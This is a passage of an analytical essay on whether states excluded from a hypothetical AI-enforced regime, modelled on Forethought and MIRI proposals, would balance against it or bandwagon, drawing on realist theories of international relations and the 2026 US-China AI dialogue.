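# Whether excluded states would balance against an AI-enforced international regime

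## The regime, the excluded states and what they could do

An AI-enforced international regime is a hypothetical arrangement in which a group of states restricts the development of advanced AI and uses AI systems to detect prohibited projects and, if necessary, disable them. Several research groups have proposed similar arrangements because they fear that an unchecked race to build stronger systems could end in war, dictatorship or the loss of human control over AI. Some states would almost certainly be outside the regime at first. An excluded state is one that the restrictions bind or target but that has no share in the regime's decisions, whether the members shut it out or it refused to join. Scholars of international relations have debated for decades whether states balance against a power that grows too strong, meaning that they act to offset it, or align with it. Excluded states would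 face that choice with a power that might be able to disable their AI projects remotely.

No such regime exists, and the closest governments have come, a dialogue between the United States and China, falls far short of one. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, he and Donald Trump agreed to talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which differ little except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), though Trump had said in September that he was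 reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

After the presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent reported a further understanding that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved in the decision. In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese firms rent, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Nothing in these understandings caps the training of AI models or provides for inspections. China had no part in deciding the chip controls, so they are closer than the dialogue to what an excluded state would experience.

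People inside the industry have asked for more. In July 2026 over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants Washington to use the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. In September Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, urged developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to slow the growth of their models' capabilities, and in November he set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably to the September essay. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed about the dangers of a commercial race but pointed out that Amodei's company was winning it and asked whether the industry should police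 itself. A government left outside a regime run by the leading AI powers could make much the same complaint.

### What AI would add to enforcement

States have long experience of enforcing bans on dangerous technology. They watch with satellites and spies, send inspectors, impose sanctions, and occasionally sabotage or bomb a facility. Existing proposals for AI mostly use the same methods. One example is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. It would use supply-chain records, power consumption, state intelligence, inspections and whistleblowers to find hidden AI chips. Scher and colleagues concede that foreign intelligence services may not see into military facilities, and that a handful of researchers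 working on a new approach with ordinary hardware could escape notice. An AI system that sifted intercepted messages, satellite images and electricity data on a very large scale might catch some of what these methods miss. This is conjecture, but better detection would leave excluded states with less to gain by hiding.

The regime could disable a project from a distance by breaking into its computers or by using controls built into the hardware beforehand. Scher and colleagues mention "killswitches" that would let the United States and China shut down each other's chip clusters, and locks that would stop a chip from running unless several parties kept renewing its licence. They offer these as options for parties worried about a member leaving, but do not include them in the draft itself. Built-in controls work only on hardware that the regime has made or handled, so against a state with its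 own chip factories the regime would have to rely on cyberattack or physical force.

AI might also widen the gap between members and outsiders while the regime operates. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, considers a project that builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. If such systems then improve themselves fast enough, the project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and power large enough to dominate every rival. It might then, for example, raise an army very quickly, disarm other powers without bloodshed, or stop rival projects "through sabotage, persuasion or force". Forethought calls this speculative and says it depends on how fast the systems improve, how long the improvement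 lasts and how much the project can do without outside suppliers.

Forethought adds that other countries might still restrain the project by threatening war, or withholding parts that chip factories need, unless it shares a copy of the model. That becomes harder if the project is a coalition that already contains the whole supply chain. Outsiders could therefore no longer restrain a coalition broad enough to enforce the rules in these ways, so they would have reason to resist early or give up on resisting.

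### Three membership cases

How excluded states respond will depend heavily on which states are in the regime and which are left out. Three cases cover most of the possibilities.

In case A, the United States and its allies run the regime and exclude China and Russia. The case is based on Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which uses Intelsat, the intergovernmental satellite consortium of the 1960s, as its template. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries essential to the chip supply chain (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). They would jointly build AGI and eventually superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. Nobody else could train a model with more than 10^27 floating-point operations (FLOP, the arithmetic steps of a training run) without the project's permission.

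Voting power is proportional to equity. The United States holds 52 per cent, the other founders 15 and states in good standing 10, and later investors can buy the remaining 23. Major decisions, including whether an outsider is in good standing, need two-thirds of the votes and the support of two-thirds of the founders. The founders' combined 67 per cent is just over two-thirds, so they could decide any outsider's status among themselves, but not if the United States voted against them.

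A state outside the project is in good standing if it has verifiably not attempted a training run above the limit without permission, and has not launched cyberattacks or other aggression against members. The project gives such a state paid access to some of its models, trade in AI products, a fraction of the profits, a fair share of newly valuable resources, and a commitment not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. It cuts every other outsider off from AI-related trade. Forethought names China and Russia as states that might end up in that position, although it would also invite China to join as a non-founding member and keeps Taiwan off the founders' list to make China more likely to accept. Case A supposes that China turns down a minority stake in a project that the United States controls. The stated penalty for staying out is economic, but case A is an AI-enforced regime because the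 founders intend to own superintelligence. An outsider would have to take that into account when judging the sovereignty commitment.

Case B puts the two leading AI powers on the same side. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China form an Executive Council that governs by consensus, and other states may sign. The regime is meant to stop anyone, including its members, from building superintelligence, possibly for decades, which is the reverse of Forethought's aim. It prohibits training above 10^24 FLOP, a thousand times lower than Forethought's limit, and requires monitoring of any cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft cites an estimate that by 2025 developers had trained about thirty models with more than ten times the training limit. The restrictions would therefore affect many more countries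 than Forethought's, including many with no ambition to build superintelligence.

Outsiders in case B face harsher terms. Members would refuse to sell them AI chips or chipmaking machines. MIRI, in a post on states that stay out, adds bans on importing their AI services and rules that forbid members' citizens and firms to help with banned research anywhere. To encourage states to join, the coalition would offer access to its supervised computing clusters, and technical help for poorer countries.

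The draft's Article XII backs this up with "protective actions", which apply to parties and non-parties alike. Any party may act on credible evidence that a state is working towards superintelligence or is about to start. Except in an emergency, it should begin with sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It may then move to cyber sabotage, seizure of chip clusters and, as a last resort, military strikes that disable or destroy hardware. The acting state must publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and may not use the operation for territorial gain or regime change. The Executive Council reviews the action and can respond if it finds the action unnecessary or disproportionate.

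Under these terms, the parties undertake not to treat a measured protective action as aggression and not to retaliate, but excluded states have made no such commitment. A state that withdraws must give twelve months' notice, and during that time it must hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. It can still be the target of protective actions afterwards. A government with many chips would therefore do better not to sign if it expects to change its mind at some point.

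In case C, all but a few small states belong. No one has drafted a separate treaty for this case, but MIRI hopes that case B will lead to it. The group wants adherence at least as wide as that of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Scher and colleagues think a coalition containing both superpowers could draw in nearly all other states. Holdouts would presumably face the same terms as in case B, with far more states available to apply them.

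AI's part in enforcement differs between the cases. In case A the members' systems keep improving, and their lead may widen at the speed that Forethought describes. In cases B and C the members have frozen their own progress, so enforcement would rest on existing models, conventional intelligence-gathering and control of hardware. The gap still grows, but more slowly, because the outsiders' chips wear out and nobody will replace them. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher, also of MIRI, rated the risk of war as low under an internationally agreed halt and high under an American national project that seeks control over AI worldwide. Case A falls somewhere between the two. They also rated the risk as high in a world with no regime, where rivals hold one another back by threatening sabotage, which some analysts call mutual assured AI malfunction. These ratings are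 the judgement of researchers who favour a halt.

Neither proposal is close to adoption. Forethought labels its note a work in progress and expects to be wrong about the specifics. Scher and colleagues write that the political will does not yet exist. The path MIRI sketches towards its treaty includes secure communication channels between American and Chinese officials, which the two governments have now promised. But it also includes domestic tracking of AI hardware, advance notice of major training runs and joint tests of verification methods.

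### What an excluded state holds

Excluded states differ most in whether they have a nuclear deterrent and a large stock of advanced chips. A nuclear deterrent makes it dangerous for the regime to use force, but it may do much less against a remote shutdown that kills nobody, since a threat of nuclear retaliation for disabled computers is hard to believe. A state can use its chips to build AI or to bargain, but having them also makes it the regime's first target.

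China has both a nuclear arsenal and a large stock of chips, and is by far the most formidable outsider in any of the cases. How far it could go alone is uncertain. AsiaOne quotes Bessent's guess that China's own chip industry is "probably many years behind", but he is an official with an interest in saying so. Russia, the other outsider in case A, has the arsenal without a comparable stock of chips. In case B the nuclear-armed outsiders could also include France, India and Pakistan, if they declined to sign. The absence of the chip-rich states would do the most damage to MIRI's plan, but MIRI expects most of them to give way because they depend on trade with the United States, China or both. A country with few chips of its own can still have leverage if it controls a narrow point in the supply chain, as the Netherlands does through ASML, the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines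 that print the most advanced chips.

Most states have neither a deterrent nor many chips. In case C, nearly all the outsiders would be such states, with the possible exception of one like North Korea. They pose little threat to the regime at first, but that could change as better algorithms reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of capability. Scher and colleagues estimate that this requirement has historically fallen by a factor of three a year, which over four years would cut it to about one eightieth. They therefore want to ban much of the underlying research. They estimate that without global enforcement, even a joint American and Chinese halt would hold for perhaps a couple of years before the next closest country caught up.

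### The possible responses

The table sets out what an excluded state could do, with an illustration of each response.

| Response | Definition | What it might look like |
|---|---|---|
| Accommodation | Accepting the stronger power's preferences without actively joining it | Giving up large training runs and taking Forethought's good-standing terms |
| Bandwagoning | Siding with the stronger power, for safety or for a share of the gains | Buying equity in the case A project, or signing the MIRI treaty for access to computing |
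| Soft balancing | Obstructing the stronger power by diplomatic, economic or institutional means without arming against it | Contesting protective actions at the UN, or withholding chip-making materials |
| Internal balancing | Building up one's own strength to offset the stronger power | Building chip factories, hardening data centres, enlarging an arsenal |
| External balancing | Allying with others to offset the stronger power | Pooling chips and researchers with other outsiders, with a promise of mutual defence |
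| Covert programme | Hiding a prohibited AI or weapons project from those who would stop it | Training a model inside a closed military site |
| Preventive attack | Striking to forestall a later loss of relative power | Destroying members' data centres before their lead becomes decisive |
| Pre-emptive attack | Striking to forestall an assault thought to be imminent | Hitting the forces that seem about to seize one's chips |

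Theories of international politics differ on which of these a state will choose, and states often mix them. A covert programme is usually internal balancing behind a show of accommodation. A state would benefit from that combination in Case A, since by seeming to comply it would get the benefits of good standing while it worked in secret. Stealing the regime's models, which Forethought expects some outsiders to attempt, also counts as internal balancing.

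A state may also stay out of the regime without balancing against it. MIRI points out that monitoring costs weigh more on small economies, and that companies would lobby their governments against joining because firms outside the agreement could undercut competitors that pay to comply. A state that stays out for such reasons is free-riding on the restraint of others. It would be balancing only if it set out to offset the regime's power, and outside observers may be unable to tell free-riding from balancing for years.

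The line between preventive and pre-emptive attack also causes problems, both for the regime's conduct and for the excluded states'. Scher and colleagues ground their protective actions in the right of self-defence and call them "pre-emptive". But the imminence test in Article XII applies to work on superintelligence, which may be years from threatening anyone. By the definitions above, a strike against that work would normally be preventive. An excluded state that expected such a strike could then, with some justification, call its own first strike pre-emptive.

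The proposals' backers accept that outsiders may resist. Forethought lists cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and war among the threats that other countries could make if the United States pursued AGI alone. MIRI worries more that a state might dash for superintelligence, believing it can get there before anyone can stop it. The agreement's members would probably try to sabotage the project, but those with their own chips might leave the agreement and join the race if they doubted that the sabotage would work.

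## When states balance and when they join the stronger side

MIRI expects most countries to sign its treaty once the United States and China have done so. This assumes that states will bandwagon, or join the stronger side, and policymakers have made similar assumptions for centuries. Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, cites the Spanish minister Olivares, who warned in 1635 that losing any one of Milan, Flanders or Germany would cost Spain the rest of its empire. He also cites Dean Acheson, who told the US cabinet in 1947 that if Greece fell under Soviet control, Turkey, Italy and France would feel the effects.

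Scholars of international relations have mostly argued that states resist a power that grows too strong. The debate continues in Washington. Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a restrained American foreign policy, describes one camp that believes global hegemony (control over how all other states behave abroad) is stable, and another that believes trying to achieve it drives other powers to balance.

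### Waltz's argument from anarchy

Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, gave the scholars' view its best-known form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He starts from anarchy, meaning that no authority stands above states to enforce their promises or protect them from one another. A state under attack has to rely on its own strength, or on allies who may let it down. Waltz infers that a state must put survival first, because it can safely pursue wealth or influence only once it is secure. A much stronger state endangers its survival whatever the stronger state's present policy, since that policy could turn hostile and nobody could stop it. States will therefore try to offset the stronger state's power, if they can, by arming or finding allies.

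Joining the weaker side can be safer for a state. Suppose three states have strengths of 5, 3 and 3. If one of the smaller states joins the strongest, the pair will defeat the third, and the junior partner will then face the strongest state alone. If the two smaller states combine, they outweigh the strongest and neither can easily dominate the other. The weaker side also needs its recruits more and so treats them better. Waltz, as quoted by Schweller, says that secondary states "flock to the weaker side" if they are free to choose. This reasoning holds only while the outsiders together can match the strongest state, and some scholars hold that balancing stops altogether once that state's power passes a certain level.

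Waltz does not claim that every state balances, or that those that do will succeed. Christensen and Snyder, in *Chain gangs and passed bucks*, point out that his theory concerns the international system as a whole, in which wars recur and balances of power keep forming. It cannot be used to predict what a particular state, such as India, would do about an AI regime. When there are several great powers, the theory is compatible with two opposite mistakes. States may tie themselves so closely to their allies that one drags the rest into war, or they may leave an ally to face the danger alone. Christensen and Snyder therefore also consider whether leaders believe that attackers or defenders have the advantage. Leaders who fear a quick and decisive attack commit to allies early, while those who trust their defences wait. Remote disablement seems to favour the attacker, so it should push outsiders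 to commit early, unless they think they can harden or hide their computers.

Waltz's theory also doesn't predict how quickly states will balance. Napoleon crushed Prussia in 1806 and Austria in 1809, but it took until 1813 for both to join Russia and Britain in the coalition that beat him. That coalition counts as a success for the theory, but an excluded state may not have years to form one. If Forethought is right that an AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage soon after its systems begin to improve themselves, a balance that formed several years later would be too late to matter.

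### Balancing against threats

Stephen Walt revised the theory in the 1980s to explain why more states allied with the United States than with the Soviet Union during the Cold War, even though the United States was stronger. He concluded that states balance against threats, and that a threat depends on a state's power, how near it is, how well it can attack, and how aggressive its intentions seem. But he kept Waltz's warning about trust, writing in *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power* (1985) that to ally with a dominant power means "placing one's trust in its continued benevolence".

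An AI-enforced regime would score very high on total power in all three membership cases, but its proximity is harder to judge. Distance normally weakens a threat because armies and navies lose strength as they travel. This is one reason distant states have found American power easier to live with than Russia's and China's neighbours have found Russian and Chinese power. A regime that disables computers over a network, or through controls built into the chips, would lose almost no strength with distance. Its proximity to a state would depend instead on how much of the state's hardware it has made or handled, and how far the state's data centres depend on outside networks. By that measure, a Gulf monarchy that runs American chips is close to the regime, and China becomes more distant as it builds its own chip factories. Geography would still matter somewhat, since inspectors, raiding parties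 and bombers have to reach their targets.

Offensive capability is the ability to threaten another state's sovereignty or territory without unacceptable losses or expense. Remote enforcement looks inherently offensive because tools for breaking into a training cluster would probably also work on the computers that run a power grid or an air-defence system. An outsider could not confirm that the regime would use them only on AI projects. Locks inside chips are less alarming because they stop only the chips that contain them, but a country that ran its hospitals, tax office and army on such chips would still give the regime great leverage.

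The regime would look threatening in its total power and offensive capability, and distance would do little to reassure outsiders, so Walt's prediction depends on how they perceive its intentions. They could judge those partly by whether the members obey their own rules. Case B looks better than case A by that measure, because its members accept the freeze they impose on others. The founders in case A forbid others to do what they are doing themselves, and they decide for themselves who is in good standing.

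Strong states may be able to avoid resistance by showing restraint, an idea that has some support. In *Keeping the World "Off-Balance"*, a paper on self-restraint in American foreign policy, Walt asked whether American dominance after the Cold War would provoke a "defensive backlash". If states balance against threats, the leading power can reduce the danger by making itself less threatening, whereas under Waltz's theory it can do little. An AI regime could, for example, submit its own clusters to inspection or keep its tools away from military networks.

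Such gestures are poor evidence of what the regime's members will want once nobody can check them, and this matters more for AI than it did for Cold War alliances. A government that misjudged American intentions in 1960 could change sides in 1965. If the regime's lead soon becomes impossible to reverse, an outsider has to judge the members' future intentions before then. The faster the gap widens, the closer Walt's prediction comes to Waltz's.

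Walt also expects the weakest states to give in, because they add little to a coalition and are the first to suffer if it fails. He thinks balancing is most likely when the threatened state is strong enough to affect the outcome, has allies available and still believes either side could win.

### Joining for profit

Schweller thinks Walt found so little bandwagoning because he examined only states that faced a serious outside threat and defined bandwagoning as siding with the source of the danger, which Schweller calls close to capitulation. This left out states that felt no threat and joined the stronger side to gain something. In Schweller's account, states balance to protect what they have and bandwagon to get what they want. Balancing requires sacrifices that bandwagoning usually does not, so he expects bandwagoning to be much more common than Waltz or Walt allowed.

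Schweller's examples come mostly from European wars. Before attacking the Dutch in 1672, Louis XIV of France bought off nearly every power that had opposed him. He promised Charles II of England £225,000 a year and land around the Scheldt estuary, and paid subsidies to several German princes. Napoleon defeated both Russia and Prussia but treated them differently. At Tilsit in 1807 he offered the tsar a wider frontier and a free hand in Finland, and two years later Russia let him beat Austria instead of using the chance to restore the balance of power. Prussia lost a third of its territory and had to house French garrisons, and it joined the coalition against him in 1813. Schweller concludes that rewards attract willing allies, while a state forced to join the stronger side will leave at the first opportunity. He adds that Napoleon brought the coalition on himself by attacking his own allies,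 including the tsar.

This favours Forethought's inducements over an approach that relies mainly on penalties. But Bavaria owned the land Napoleon gave it, and could tax it and recruit soldiers there, whereas the regime can switch off access to a model whenever it likes. Schweller quotes the historian Roy Douglas, who observed that Stalin's spoils from his pact with Hitler also gave him strength to resist Hitler later. A state that only has access to a model gains little of that strength. The regime would find such a state easier to control, but a government that thought ahead would ask for something it could keep, such as chips or the model itself.

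There is also evidence that rewards do little to win allies. Schweller reports that Walt studied superpower aid to the Middle East during the Cold War and found that by itself it had "relatively little impact" on alignment. Access to AI that can do most economically useful work might be worth far more than any aid budget, so this finding is only weak evidence about how states would respond to Forethought's offer.

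Schweller argues that the best predictor of which side a state joins is whether its political goals are compatible with that side's. Satisfied states join a coalition that defends the existing order, even when it is the stronger side, and he calls this "piling on". Dissatisfied states follow a rising power that promises to change the order, as jackals follow a lion. In 1940, for example, the British ambassador urged Stalin to help restore the European balance of power, and Stalin replied that the old balance had oppressed the Soviet Union as well as Germany.

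A regime that freezes AI development preserves the existing ranking of states, so it should attract states that are content with their place. A project that builds superintelligence would change the ranking, and states would join it for a share in the new order. A few states will want the top place for themselves, and Schweller says that powers with unlimited aims cannot bandwagon, because others bandwagon with them.

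Some of Walt's other critics explain alliances by what rulers need at home. A government afraid of a coup may side with a foreign power it dislikes to defeat domestic enemies. The regime's surveillance systems could strongly attract some of these governments, while others would see its inspectors as the bigger danger to their rule.

### Passing the buck

States that agree a power is dangerous may still fail to resist it together, because each would rather leave the work to the others and still benefit. John Mearsheimer, another American realist, calls this buck-passing and thinks threatened great powers usually prefer it to balancing when another state can carry the burden. He expects it to become less common as the leading power grows, because the danger becomes too great to leave to others. In *Offshore Balancing*, Mearsheimer and Walt (2016) recommend a version of it to the United States,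 which they think should intervene only when necessary and encourage other countries to take the lead in checking rising powers.

States have sometimes done well by leaving the balancing to others. The National Interest's *Realism and Foreign Policy Strategies* disputes the idea that states should balance as a general rule, pointing out that Britain did well by sitting out the wars of German and Italian unification. Passing the buck also worked in several of the nineteenth century's crises over the declining Ottoman Empire. Britain could safely stay out of the unification wars because nothing that happened in them put it permanently at another power's mercy.

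With AI, waiting could be much more dangerous, but acting would also be harder than in an ordinary alliance. A coalition of outsiders would have to pool chips, researchers and eventually a model. If one partner kept a copy of the model and improved it in secret, the others would have exchanged one dominant power for another. The two smaller states in the earlier example were safe together because neither could overpower the other, and an AI breakthrough by one of them would remove that safety. The first government to organise resistance would also give the regime a reason to disable that government's clusters first. For these reasons, outsiders might well fail to build a rival project even if they agreed that someone should.

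### Case A: the American-led regime

China and Russia are the most capable states outside the regime in case A. France, India and Pakistan also have nuclear weapons and are not on Forethought's list of founders, but they could remain in good standing and are more likely to bargain than to ally with China.

The theories mostly agree that China would balance against the regime. Waltz would expect it to build up its own chips and AI and to seek allies. Walt would expect the same, because China already faces American chip controls and is unlikely to see the founders' intentions as benign. Schweller would see China as a great power with its own ambitions and no reason to settle for a junior share. China also could not leave the balancing to another state, since no other outsider could build a competitive project.

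The theories make different predictions about Russia. Waltz would expect it to join China on the weaker side. Walt would expect it to oppose whichever side threatened it more. China is far stronger than Russia and shares a long border with it, which would normally matter a great deal, but the border matters less if the regime can reach Russian computers from anywhere. If Russia passed the buck, it would encourage China to resist while doing little itself. On Schweller's account, Russia might side with whoever offered more, and the founders could reward it for staying neutral. Hitler did this when he let smaller powers take territory so that they would not join a coalition against him. The founders could offer Russia good standing on generous terms, although this would greatly weaken their claim that the rules are the same for everyone.

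A chip-rich state without nuclear weapons, such as a Gulf monarchy that hosts large data centres, would probably accept the regime's terms whichever theory is right. Its chips come from the regime's members, and it cannot replace them. Such a country does not meet Waltz's condition that a state must be free to choose, though it might if China's chip industry caught up. Weak states would also comply, some because they had no choice and others because they wanted what the regime offered. If the benefits stopped or a Chinese alternative became available, those that had complied only because they had no choice would start to leave.

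### Case B: the American and Chinese regime

The potential outsiders in case B include Britain, France, Russia, India and Pakistan, which all have nuclear weapons. They also include the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which control much of the equipment, materials and manufacturing that advanced chips require. If these states refused to sign and worked together, they could probably train powerful models without American or Chinese help. Outsiders have more to combine in this case than in any other, and it is also the case on which the theories differ most.

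Waltz's logic suggests that excluded states would form a coalition against the regime. A smaller state can normally protect itself by playing the United States and China off against each other, and a joint regime would remove that option. Even long-standing American allies would have to wonder what else the two might decide together.

Walt would expect less resistance to a regime that restrains its own members and lets others join, because it looks less aggressive. Much would depend on how the members used their right to take protective actions. If they bombed a research centre in a country that believed its work was harmless, other outsiders could quickly come to see the regime as more aggressive.

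Schweller argues that a state's choice depends on how satisfied it is with the current order. Japan or Germany might join the stronger side, since a freeze would protect a world in which they are rich and safe. India, which expects to rise, might object to an agreement that keeps the current order in place for decades. India also has a nuclear arsenal and many engineers, so it is a better candidate to lead a rival group than one would guess from its current stock of chips.

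Buck-passing, in which each state leaves the risk of resisting to others, may decide the outcome. If the Dutch government withheld chipmaking machines to force better terms, every other outsider would benefit, but the Netherlands alone would face sanctions from the world's two largest economies. Japan and South Korea would face the same calculation, and they also rely on American protection. Nuclear-armed outsiders could perhaps protect these countries from bombing, but hardly from a remote shutdown. Most chip-rich states would therefore most likely comply quietly and engage in soft balancing that does each of them little harm. France and India could hold out for longer.

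### Case C: a nearly universal regime

Case C lacks every condition that Walt considers favourable to balancing, including capable allies, so he would expect the small outsiders to give in. Waltz's theory adds little here, because a coalition of the last few holdouts could not come close to matching the members' power.

Unlike most excluded states, a nuclear-armed holdout such as North Korea would not give in, but it could balance only by relying on its own arsenal and hiding its AI work. Rewards might not tempt its rulers, since they would have to admit inspectors into a country that they control partly by keeping foreigners out. A chip-rich state would have more bargaining power while the regime was still growing. The last few countries with large clusters could demand large concessions for signing, but everyone else would stop supplying those that waited too long.

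The weak outsiders in case C could still pass the buck, in a sense, by waiting for members to quarrel. China or the United States might leave, and both would then need partners. The main source of organised resistance to a nearly universal regime would thus be its own members, which alliance theories treat as states with separate interests even after they have signed.

### Whether an institution changes the prediction

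These theories all grew out of rivalry between states such as France, Austria and the Soviet Union. A regime with voting rules, published procedures and open membership may seem different, because outsiders can ask to join and may have friends among the members.

Waltz's wording is broad enough to cover an AI-enforced regime. In a passage Schweller quotes, he says that excessive power in the hands of "one state or coalition of states elicits the opposition of others". A stronger objection is that the regime might end the anarchy his argument assumes. Waltz accepts in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* that a theory no longer applies once the conditions it assumes have changed. If an authority could reliably stop any state from building dangerous AI, states might have less need to protect themselves, much as citizens with a working police force have less need for weapons.

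That reply fits members better than outsiders. Members have votes, can appeal to the council and can expect protection in return for obeying. An excluded state faces the enforcement without these benefits, and would find it hard to distinguish from the power of the countries that carry it out. It would want to know who operates the AI systems, who holds the keys to the chip locks and who could order their use against the wishes of the others. In case A, that is largely the United States, which can block any major decision. In case B, any party may begin a protective action by itself, so an outsider would have to plan for the United States or China deciding to act alone.

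The institution's form still affects the prediction through Walt's fourth factor. Rules that make members agree before acting give an outsider some evidence about how the members will behave, provided that no single member can get around the rules. Shared control of the enforcement systems, with several governments each having to approve an operation before the software will run, would be stronger evidence than a promise to consult. It would also make enforcement slower, and outsiders could try to win over the most reluctant government.

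## Whether overwhelming power makes resistance futile

Waltz's expectation that states will balance assumes that they have some chance of matching the strongest power. When the Soviet Union collapsed, he and other scholars predicted that new great powers would soon rise to check the United States. William Wohlforth, a political scientist, thought they had underestimated the American lead. His paper *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) argued that a world with a single great power was both durable and peaceful, and that the main threat to it was an American withdrawal from world affairs. If he was right that the size of the American lead kept other states from resisting, a regime with a large enough lead in AI might also meet little resistance.

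### Why rivals might give up

Wohlforth argues that a government that wants to displace the leading state must expect either to defeat it in war or to outlast it in a long rivalry. In the 1990s no government could expect either against the United States, so a challenge would only have attracted what he calls the leader's "focused enmity". Competition for first place, an important source of earlier wars, therefore stops. The leader can also end quarrels between other states by taking sides, since everyone knows which side will then win. Smaller states have less reason to arm against one another, and they side with the leader for as long as they would lose too much by balancing. Monteiro (2011) quotes this argument at length in *Unrest Assured* in order to dispute it.

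Weaker states could in principle combine, as they did against Napoleon. Wohlforth replies that alliances produce and use power much less efficiently than a single state does, because each member keeps control of its own forces and may leave when the burden grows. He also argues that geography protects the United States. The great coalitions of the past formed against land powers such as France and Germany, which had strong neighbours on several sides. The United States is an ocean away from every potential rival, and those rivals are close to one another. If China armed to match the United States, its neighbours Japan, India and Russia would feel the effects first, and some of them would arm against China. For both reasons, Wohlforth thinks a leading state can be safe from balancing with less than half of the world's power.

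Only part of the point about geography applies to an AI-enforced regime. India would probably fear a Chinese breakthrough in AI at least as much as an American one, so local rivalries would still divide the excluded states. But the oceans, which made American power less alarming to distant states, would not slow a remote shutdown.

It is also unclear whether a lead in AI alone would amount to overwhelming power. Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth (2009), in *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences*, call a system unipolar only if one state is in a class by itself in every category of capability: population and territory, resources, economy, military strength and the competence of its institutions. By their figures, the United States produced 27.5 per cent of world output in 2006, compared with China's 5.5 per cent, and accounted for about 46 per cent of world military spending.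 They also distinguish these resources from influence, since a state may have them and still fail to get its way.

In case A, the regime's lead would at first lie mostly in AI and the chips behind it. Forethought argues that sufficiently capable AI could quickly produce a lead in everything else. Until it did, China would still have its factories and its army, and Wohlforth's conclusion would not follow. *The Myth of Multipolarity* (Brooks 2023), which Wohlforth co-wrote, still puts the United States well ahead of China, but a reply carried by the Cato Institute calls unipolarity "an artifact of the past", and Toft (2025) judges that the system is most likely changing. Case B comes much closer to Wohlforth's conditions because it joins the two strongest states.

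Either regime would be an alliance, though, and would suffer from the same inefficiency that Wohlforth sees in coalitions of weaker states. This matters most in case B, where the Executive Council has to reach consensus and its two leading members distrust each other. Two rivals that together held half the world's power would be less intimidating than a single state with the same share.

### The security curve

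States may balance against a power at some levels of its strength and submit to it at others. *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics* (Fiammenghi 2011) plots a state's security (its probability of survival) against its share of the military capabilities in the system. When the state is weak, any gain in power makes it safer, because it becomes a more useful ally and a harder target while still posing too little danger for its adversaries to unite against it.

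Once a state's share of military capabilities passes a certain point, further gains make it less safe. Its allies already have the protection they wanted, so they notice its growing control over them, and some leave. Neutral states see that they will have to submit if one side wins outright, and they begin to choose sides. Fiammenghi calls this point the security threshold and puts it at about one-third of the system's military capabilities, a figure he takes from a study of land powers in Europe. If the state keeps growing, it reaches an absolute security threshold, past which no coalition could defeat it. In theory this lies at 50 per cent, but he sets it at about 45 per cent because running an alliance uses resources. The remaining states then have no choice but to side with the leader, and its security rises again.

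Fiammenghi uses the curve to reconcile two schools that seem to contradict each other. In this account, concentrated power provokes balancing in the middle of the curve, as one school holds, and produces stability at the far end, as the other holds.

He also argues that counting how many states balance is a poor way to judge whether balancing has occurred. Denmark and Saxony sided with Napoleon, but France's security depended on what Austria, Britain and Russia did. The same would be true of an AI-enforced regime. If a hundred countries without large chip clusters signed MIRI's treaty, their signatures would be little evidence of whether the treaty could withstand opposition from France and India, or from China if it left.

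The speed of AI progress matters because it affects how quickly a leader could move along the curve. When the leader has one-third of the system's capabilities, the others together have twice as much. When it has 45 per cent, they have only about 1.2 times as much. To get from one threshold to the other, the leader's capabilities must grow by a factor of about 1.64 relative to everyone else's combined. This takes about five years if they grow 10 per cent a year faster than the others', and less than nine months if they double relative to the others' every year.

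Coalitions against a rising power have often needed years to form, so a leader that gained overwhelming power in nine months might meet no organised opposition. Fiammenghi allows for this when he says that balancing fails if the leader rises too fast for others to respond. But military capabilities probably could not grow that fast even if software did, because somebody has to build the missiles, drones and ships. The prospect of such a rapid rise would also give outsiders a reason to act before it began.

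The thresholds are rough. Fiammenghi took the 45 per cent from another scholar's description of a nearly unipolar system, and says researchers may have to work out the figures separately for each historical system. He warns that raising the threshold whenever balancing failed to appear would make the theory impossible to refute. It is also unclear what the percentages should measure when the contest is over AI. Shares of the world's advanced chips would give very different answers from shares of its soldiers or warheads.

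His main modern example is weak evidence about a regime that is still forming. He places the United States past the absolute threshold, which fits its 46 per cent share of military spending in 2006. But it passed that threshold because its only rival collapsed. The Soviet Union had roughly balanced it for decades, and no other state had to decide whether to resist while the American share climbed from a third to nearly half. The absence of a coalition against the United States in the 1990s is therefore better evidence of how states respond to an established leader than of how they respond to a rising one.

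### What outsiders would get for giving in

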